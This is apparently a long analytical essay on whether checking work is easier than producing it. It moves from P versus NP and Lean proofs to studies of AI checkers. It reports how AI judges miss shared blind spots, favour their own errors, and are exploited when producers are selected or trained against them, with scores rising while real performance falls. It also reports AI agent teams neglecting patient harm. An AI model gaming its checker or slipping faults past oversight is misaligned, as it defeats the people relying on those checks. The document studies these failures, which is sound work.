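Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time without being given that evidence.

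The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. Suppose a host is deciding which of 100 people to invite, subject to 400 rules. Each rule has three conditions joined by "or", such as "Anna comes, or Ben stays at home, or Chloe comes". The problem is whether any guest list satisfies every rule. Checking a proposed list takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Finding a list that works is harder because there are 2^100 possible lists. According to the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the fastest method on record in August 2026 needs a number of steps that grows roughly like 1.307^n for n people.

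| People | Rules | Look-ups to check a list | Possible lists | Steps to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1,200 | 10^30 | 4 × 10^11 |
| 200 | 800 | 2,400 | 10^60 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 10^301 | 10^116 |

Nobody has proved that the gap has to be this wide, or even that finding a list must take more than polynomial time. The second point is the P versus NP question, which is still open. If P equals NP, finding an answer to any NP problem takes at most polynomially longer than checking one.

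In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ. It holds that 3-SAT with n variables (the people in the example) takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed fraction ε. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

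2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent is now a fraction of n that shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor of one, it is 66% of n when n is 2^100 and 13% when n is 2^10,000. The older record method's exponent is about 39% of n, so even with that constant, the new formula would give a smaller exponent only for more than 2^500 variables, which far exceeds the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

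The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*) estimated that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT only at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables or more. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2^(8.6 billion). In a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can gain anything below about 2^6,000 variables.

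The refutation therefore narrows the known gap between finding and checking in theory, but not for any problem that anyone could write down. Brunner and colleagues suggest falling back on a weaker conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. It rules out running times of 2^(n^c), where n is the number of variables and c is any fixed power below one, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, and many results that relied on the 1999 hypothesis still hold under it with slightly weaker numbers.

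Even if P and NP differ, quick checking covers only the "yes" answers, where a solution exists. When no guest list works, nobody knows of a short proof that would always show it. Code review has the same problem, because one working attack reveals a security hole, but a thousand failed attacks don't show that the code is secure.

### When the buyer can refuse

By definition, NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it is a biased sample for judging whether checking is easier than producing in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing.

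The usual counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. One hard case is a program that searches the consequences of the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction and stops only if it finds one. To determine whether it halts, a checker would have to determine whether those axioms are consistent.

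People who want to delegate work to AI can reply that a buyer can reject programs that are hard to check. Someone who needs a program that halts can accept only programs that have no loops or calls to themselves, or that come with a readable proof that they halt. Similarly, a shopper who wants at least 500 grams of flour but has an inaccurate scale can refuse a bag that reads 501 and ask for a fuller one.

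A hard check often becomes easy when the producer also supplies the working. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but someone who receives only the product may be unable to establish that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also sends the factors, a computer can confirm the claim in moments.

A buyer who refuses work that is hard to check also turns away good work. This matters little when another attempt costs a few cents, as it often does with AI. A software company can reject a program merely because it is hard to follow, but a patent office has to examine an application even if its subject is difficult.

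The reply is also weaker if training has rewarded the producer for getting past the check. Suppose that of 100 programs, 80 are sound, 15 are visibly faulty and 5 look sound but have hidden faults. A buyer who rejects the 15 keeps 85 programs, of which 6% are faulty. A stricter buyer who also rejects 40 sound programs for being hard to follow keeps 45, of which 11% are faulty. Being stricter lowers the share of faulty programs only if hidden faults are more common in programs that are hard to follow.

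A second AI system could search for the hidden faults. The buyer can usually confirm a specific fault easily by running the attack. If the second system reports nothing, however, the buyer learns something only if that system finds most faults of this kind. Experience is a poor guide to how often it finds them, because people rarely hear about faults that nobody was able to recognise. The buyer therefore needs measurements from items where somebody already knows whether there is a fault.

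### Mathematical proofs in Hard2Verify

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives several reasons why checking can be easier than producing. Checking that a guest list meets given requirements takes less computing than finding one that does, and a name is easier to recognise than to recall. People can tell that a painting is good without being able to paint. Most experiments on AI models concern mathematics and facts, where experimenters can establish the right answer.

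For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, most of them proofs or other open-ended answers. Mathematically trained annotators graded every step in 200 solutions and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Of the 1,860 steps, they marked 1,080 right and 780 wrong.

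Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

This standard is easy to meet, however. If 58 of 100 steps are right, a checker that approves all 100 judges 58 correctly, as many as the producer got right. Any checker that catches more wrong steps than it flags right ones does better. The averages Pandit and colleagues published imply that GPT-4.1, one of the 29 AI checkers they tested, caught about 14% of the wrong steps and flagged about 2% of the right ones. On those 100 steps, it would judge 63 correctly, more than the producer's 58, but miss 36 of the 42 wrong steps.

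The best checker, GPT-5, did far better, with an average accuracy of 87% across right and wrong steps. The weakest ones approved nearly everything. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better checkers, so checking a proof seems to require some of the skill needed to write one. Longer reasoning also helped, raising one open model, gpt-oss-120B, from 61 to 75 on a 100-point score that balances both kinds of error. For a smaller model in the same family, taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts barely helped.

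The experiment also gives an idea of how long careful human checking takes. The grading took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write one. People therefore spent roughly ten times as long establishing which steps were right as the model spent writing them. An ordinary review could be quicker, because the 500 hours include several rounds of review and an ordinary referee could stop at the first serious mistake.

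### Stronger producers make errors that are harder to catch

The models in Hard2Verify are more than a year old, and current ones would score higher. Whether checking can keep pace depends more on how the gap changes when producers and checkers both improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models, each serving as both producer and checker. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and all had known answers. Each producer answered every problem 64 times, and the checkers judged eight of those answers, half right and half wrong where possible.

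The checkers caught a much smaller share of wrong answers when the producer was strong. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak producer, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak producers often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong producers tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked correct.

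A better producer may therefore not reduce the number of errors that get through. If the weak producer is wrong on 50 of 100 problems and the checker catches 68% of those errors, 16 remain. If the stronger producer is wrong on only 20 and the checker catches 17% of those errors, about 17 remain. The producers' error rates are invented, but they show that a lower catch rate can cancel out a 60% drop in errors.

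A stronger checker could restore the balance, but how much it helped depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. On hard verbal problems, stronger checkers did no better than weak ones.

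Part of the explanation is that the models often checked an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. In 39% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. A checker that works this way repeats the producer's work, so it saves little effort and fails on problems it can't solve.

Checking did help weaker producers. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than that of the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. Someone who can run only a small producer may therefore get much of the benefit of a larger one by adding a good checker. For strong producers, the same filter improved accuracy by at most about ten points.

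These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern could persist if producers and checkers improve together. Repeating the experiment with current models would show whether it has.

### Recognising facts is easier than recalling them

The gap between checking and producing appears more reliably for facts. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training continued on unrelated facts, they soon could no longer recall the invented ones, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

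Larger commercial models show the same gap on real facts that people rarely write about. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about such a score, Alice is right, and they ask GPT 5.4 to check both versions. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

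| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one of two candidate scores, it picks the right one 97% of the time. It is much less accurate when asked for the score directly, but the 97% figure depends on someone having supplied the right score as one of the candidates. An institution that receives mostly wrong claims would fare worse. If 100 of 1,000 submitted scores were correct, the model would accept 80 of those and 108 of the 900 wrong ones.

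Models that check facts from memory also tend to approve claims that used to be true. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with the American music charts. They rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not close the gap between recall and recognition. For facts that change, a database lookup is a better check than a model's memory.

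### What a check costs in computing

These experiments compare how accurately models check and produce, but they don't show how much computing each takes. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured that in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. One checker, a small model, read each solution once and gave it a score. Heimdall, a much larger checker, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

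| | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 100% | 24 minutes |
| Scoring each solution once | 2% | 1.7 seconds |
| Reasoning about each solution twice | about 310% | 57 minutes |

Even a single round of reasoning about each solution took over 50% more computing than writing it. Whether checking is cheaper than producing thus depends on the checker, and the cheap one was not very good on its own:

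| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One solution at random | 51.9% |
| The solution with the highest score | 60.8% |
| The most common answer among the 32 | 66.6% |
| An answer that combines high scores with many votes | 69.1% |

Simply counting votes beat the scoring checker. Adding the scores to the vote gained another 2.5 percentage points for almost no extra computing.

Montgomery and colleagues then gave both approaches equal resources. With less than about 22 minutes per problem, writing and scoring more solutions worked better than spending part of the time on Heimdall's reasoning, at one point by 15.3 percentage points. With more time, each additional solution helped less, and Heimdall did better.

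This result applies to a producer choosing among its own attempts. A journal that receives one paper can't take a vote among 32 versions of it, and a prose argument has no final number to vote on. The journal can use either the score alone or the reasoning that takes far more compute. OpenAI's code reviewer looks only for particular faults and uses little compute, which suggests that there is a middle option.

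### Formal proof as the best case

Checking is cheapest where the producer has to supply a proof that a program can follow line by line. In Lean, the proof checker introduced earlier, this works as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem and the definitions it uses in Lean's formal language.
2. The producer writes a proof, usually with the help of routines that fill in small steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules of logic.
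4. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bug that affects it, the theorem follows from its definitions and the axioms (basic assumptions) that the proof uses. This holds no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or how persuasive its prose version sounds. A producer could still cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or leaving a placeholder in place of a step. Lean has a command that lists every assumption a proof relies on, so a reader can find such tricks in seconds.

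A person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, and this takes care because formal language can differ from ordinary mathematics in surprising ways. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives, and dividing by zero gives 0. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, it is provable that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such number exists.

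The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why the statement checked in Lean needs reading. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the paper's exact formula would be mistaken.

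Verifying OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took much less time than making the proof intelligible. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on October 16 and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. Three experts then spent ten days making it more readable, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and nobody had analysed all of the material when OpenAI published it. Impagliazzo, Paturi, and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent group to examine and explain the proof.

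In The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, Impagliazzo regrets that no human found the proof and could describe the thinking behind it, and worries that people will mainly be left to verify what AI discovers. Lean does most of the verifying for formal proofs, but someone still has to work out why a proof works and what it is good for. For example, it took Majdoddin's calculation to show that the algorithm is useless in practice, because the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

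### Hundreds of manuscripts and one enormous theorem

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model at once. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which leaves nearly 400 without such code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker catches a wrong sign in a proof step, which a tired reader can miss.

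The three withdrawals out of 722 include only errors that somebody found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. To find the rest, people would have to read the manuscripts. If comparing a formal statement with its manuscript takes an hour, the roughly 325 manuscripts with code need about 40 working days. If refereeing each of the others takes two days, they need almost 800. Both times are guesses, but the manuscripts without code would still take up most of the work even if refereeing were several times faster.

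A mathematical advisory panel set up by OpenAI wants to shift more of the work of checking to the producer. It recommended that AI companies publish results with formal proofs and explain how they selected the problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The panel also wants experts to be paid to analyse the results, a task that proof checkers do not do.

Formalisation can also check work that people finished long ago. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

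At ten pages a day, one expert would need about seven years of work to read the original proof. With the formal version, the expert has to read the statement, which is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The definitions of those families and exceptions are long and technical, though far shorter than the proof, and an error in one of them could change what the theorem means.

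The 24 days are part of the effort too, and formalisation counts as checking only because the kernel is so dependable. If a model had instead rewritten the 15,000 pages in clearer prose, somebody would have had to check the new version as well. The method therefore doesn't carry over to most of what institutions receive, such as business plans, because nobody can state in Lean what makes a plan sensible.

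### From proofs to long-range advice

Outside formal proof, some checks still take little work. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without reconstructing it, from unbounded ones. A student who is told that x = 3 solves x² + 2x = 15 can put 3 into the equation and get 15, without knowing how to solve it. No such test can show whether an equation was the right description of the problem. For example, if a population doubles every year for three years, the data fit both a model of unlimited growth and one in which growth soon levels off. Osano argues that judging such a choice takes about as much competence as making it, and often more, because a plausible mistake is harder to spot than to avoid.

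Most of these comparisons assume that the producer and the checker have similar resources, but in practice a person often checks what a machine produces. Suppose a scientist takes 300 hours to write a paper and a referee takes six hours to review it, or 2% as long. If an AI system writes the paper for $20 and the referee's time is worth $100 an hour, checking costs 30 times as much as producing, even though the review is no harder. When production is this cheap, checking stays cheaper only if a machine can do it too.

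A rough ranking of common outputs, from the cheapest to check to the most expensive, might look like this:

| Output | How to check it | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Reading the statement and definitions |
| Solution to an equation, or a timetable | Put the answer back into the conditions | Confirming that the conditions are the right ones |
| Statement of fact | Look it up | Choosing a reliable and current source |
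| Program | Run tests | Finding cases that the tests leave out |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Follow every step | Most of the work, unless someone formalises it |
| Research paper | Examine the data, methods and reasoning | Most of the work, and sometimes repeating the study |
| Claim that an invention is new | Search everything published before | Deciding when the search has gone far enough |
| Long-range advice | Wait for the outcome | Working out whether the advice caused it |

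A single document can contain several kinds of claim. Majdoddin's paper, written with Claude models, labels each statement as a proved theorem, a computed value, an argued claim or a result that depends on a stated condition. It also names the script that produced the computed values, so readers can rerun it and spend most of their effort on the arguments. Such labelling takes the producer little effort and would help reviewers in other fields.

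Long-range advice remains the hardest to check because feedback takes so long to arrive. A consultant's ten-year plan may include forecasts for the next quarter, which people can check sooner. These forecasts test whether the consultant understands the business, but the plan can fail even if they are correct.

Measurement could settle the disagreement about keeping pace for the middle of the table, especially programs, prose proofs and research papers. Researchers would need items whose faults they already know. For prose proofs, they could compare the errors reviewers find in the prose version with those that turned up when somebody formalised it. For programs and papers, they could use faults that came to light later. They would vary the time reviewers get per item, with and without AI assistance, and then repeat the test with output from a stronger producer.

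The results might look like this, with invented figures for 100 items:

| | Older producer | Stronger producer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 20 | 5 |
| Found with two hours per item | 85% | 60% |
| Missed with two hours per item | 3 | 2 |
| Found with eight hours per item | 95% | 85% |
| Missed with eight hours per item | 1 | 0.75 |

Here the stronger producer's faults are harder to find, and reviewers need four times as long to catch 85% of them. Yet with two hours per item, reviewers miss fewer faults than before because the stronger producer makes fewer. If it also produced twice as many items, reviewers would need twice as many hours in total and would miss four faults for every three they missed before. A study that reported only the checkers' accuracy, or only how many errors the producers made, would not show which of these cases applied.

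## Whether AI checkers miss what AI producers get wrong

A checker's recall measures what share of faults it catches, but not which ones. If 5% of a producer's outputs are faulty and a checker misses one fault in ten, 0.5% of all outputs have undetected faults. Suppose instead that half of the faults lie in a blind spot the checker shares with the producer. The checker misses all of those and still misses one in ten of the rest, so 2.5% + 0.25% = 2.75% of all outputs have undetected faults, more than five times as many.

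Adding checkers helps only with the faults outside the blind spot:

| Checkers | Slip through if errors are independent | Slip through if half the faults lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.525% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 2.5025% |

Adding more checkers with that blind spot never brings the figure below 2.5%. Catalini and colleagues warn against AI-led verification because of such an overlap, but they assume its size.

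An AI checker misses more faults when it shares the producer's weaknesses, and a second checker adds less when it misses the same faults as the first. Much of the available data is only indirect evidence of these overlaps, because it shows whether models make the same mistakes when they answer the same questions.

### The same wrong answers from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more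 often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both models fail on the same question. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error.

The results are relevant to a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the one being checked. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

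Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked models for actual verdicts. They first needed a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they agree in this way on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and 100%. The researchers refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for the models' confidence.

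Nine AI judges marked the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

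In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of forecasting, Spiro (2026) found even stronger correlations. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

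A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this formula, three models with r at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 1/r, or about 1.3. Spiro gives that limit as the value for three models.

The correlation between forecasters' errors probably overstates the problem for checkers. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.8, although neither overlooked anything. The correlation therefore partly reflects events that nobody could have foreseen. It is more relevant to long-range advice than to code, where a reviewer can find the fault at the time of review.

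*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine AI judges that classified texts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no way of counting their votes could have got those items right. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item.

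### Two kinds of checker, one set of errors

Checkers that work differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that reason before they answer. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. Each of the five models gave 5,003 ratings, judging essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria.

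Rao and Callison-Burch picked out 84 wrong ratings in which Jev was most confident. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

This overlap limits a popular way of saving money, in which a cheap checker decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive checker. The arrangement often cut costs by more than half, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models. But it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and having the judges vote did no better.

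Unlike the multiple-choice studies, this study measures checking itself. It covers overlap between checkers but not between checkers and a producer, since people wrote some of the texts. It counts any departure from human ratings as an error, though the human raters often disagreed. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 were on items with several raters, and the raters had split on 62 of them. The raters may have followed conventions that weren't written into the criteria, in which case better instructions would remove some of the shared errors.

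### Whether a model spares its own errors

Measuring the overlap between producer and checker takes some care, because some checkers are lenient and some producers make convincing mistakes. Suppose that models A and B each check wrong answers from both, and accept these shares of them:

| | Wrong answers by A | Wrong answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by A | 50% | 30% |
| Checked by B | 40% | 40% |

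On average, the models accept 45% of their own wrong answers and 35% of each other's. The extra 10 percentage points come from something specific to a model checking itself. They can't be explained by some checkers being more lenient or some producers being more convincing, because each checker and each producer has equal weight in both averages.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a larger version of this comparison, in which six models answered questions about medical images and checked the answers without knowing which model had given each one. After statistical adjustment, all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Shared blind spots or a preference for a familiar style of answer could explain this.

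*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, the increase in accuracy from keeping only the answers a checker accepts. If a producer is right on 60% of problems, and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the producer and checker came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

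Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by two older families. A second check by the same model would then mostly repeat the first, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to both write and review code, as OpenAI does. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of mixing families, because a strong model's partners in other families included much weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch.

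### When producers search for approval

Developers often generate many attempts and keep the one the checker scores highest, or train the producer to get high scores from the checker. Both methods favour outputs that the checker overrates.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate the effect for a simple case:

1. A producer makes N candidates. Their true quality and the checker's scores both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them.
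2. The checker picks the candidate with the highest score.
3. On average, that candidate's true quality is above the mean by ρ times as many standard deviations as its score.

Among 100 candidates, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Selecting that candidate with a perfect checker (ρ = 1) improves quality by the full 2.5 standard deviations. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 improves it by only 1.25, because the other half of the winning score is error in the candidate's favour. The imperfect checker needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect one achieves with 10.

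The figure of one half holds only under the bell-curve assumption. In a test with small computer programs, a checker with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the gain that a perfect checker would. An AI judge of Python code achieved 74%, although its correlation with the results of running the code was only 0.12. It scored most programs inaccurately but was good at picking a good one.

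That judge also got worse as the number of candidates grew, achieving 84% of the possible gain with two candidates and 73% with 32. A stronger judge's share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Better judges may therefore remain effective when choosing among many candidates, at least on problems well within their ability.

Checkers can overrate work even when the producer isn't trying to deceive them. From 32 honest attempts at each problem, Reddy and Karmakar took the one the judge overrated most. On average, its score was 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, because real selection goes by the score alone and often picks a good program. Training a model against a fixed checker did more damage. The checker's scores rose while performance, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. When they refitted the checker during training, using real test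 results for about a tenth of the outputs, performance was six times as high as with the fixed checker.

Selection also makes a second checker less useful. If an agent repairs every fault that the checker in the opening example flags, 2.75% of all outputs will still be faulty, and most of these (2.5% of all outputs) will have faults in the checker's blind spot. A second checker with the same blind spot will approve nearly all of the faulty outputs, and the institution may mistake that approval for confirmation.

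### What nobody shows the checker

Even very different models can miss the same error if they all lack the information needed to catch it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost, although one listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but it found the error once it could read the passages.

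Kumar and colleagues had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They measured each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims passed. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it didn't make up for the missing document.

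A judge that lacks the necessary information can do harm if a system acts on its reports. In another experiment, models wrote 1,080 texts that had to meet 1,664 requirements on matters such as length, format and keywords, then revised them. A program counted how many requirements the revisions met.

| What the model received | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Before revision) | 84% |
| Report by a judge that saw only the text | 70% |
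| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report by a judge that also saw the requirements | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

The uninformed judge's reports led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and to break 331 they had met. Few real checkers have as little information as this judge. But in a smaller trial, where the judge was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

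A checker can work well with only part of the source, and some extra material makes it less accurate. When the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall and raised slightly more false alarms. When the judge of a news summary received a correct reference summary as well as the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of sound sentences, compared with 31% with the article alone. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge treated those as errors. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

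### Agents that leave the checking to others

A team of AI agents can miss a fault that any one of them would have caught alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

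In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the lone agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two less capable models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

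The team's agents tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part, as people in organisations often do when nobody is responsible for the whole. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system, and a group chat did not reliably help either. Naming one of the eight programmers as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Adding a safety specification written by the manager to this arrangement was the most reliable remedy. A safety lead adds no agents to the team, whereas one of the review schemes gave every programmer a reviewer.

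These results concern a conflict between two goals, so a low score may reflect a choice to save money as well as a missed fault. Every team also consisted of copies of one Claude model, and mixed teams might behave differently. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

### Different models, evidence and tools

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of adding a different model. Reviewers checked 30 pieces written by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. The two Claude reviews also overlapped more. Both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 41% for the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair.

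However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, within the experiment's precision. The improvement may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from it being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third company, did no better than Claude alone. A different model is worth adding if it is also a good reviewer, but even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

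A checker can also differ from the producer in what it examines. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a model can catch its own errors by comparing several attempts, focusing on one claim at a time and looking up new evidence. Disagreements between the attempts show which claims to check. If all the attempts make the same mistake, the checker has to test claims on which they agree, and it will still miss the error if it skips the mistaken claim or finds no evidence that settles it.

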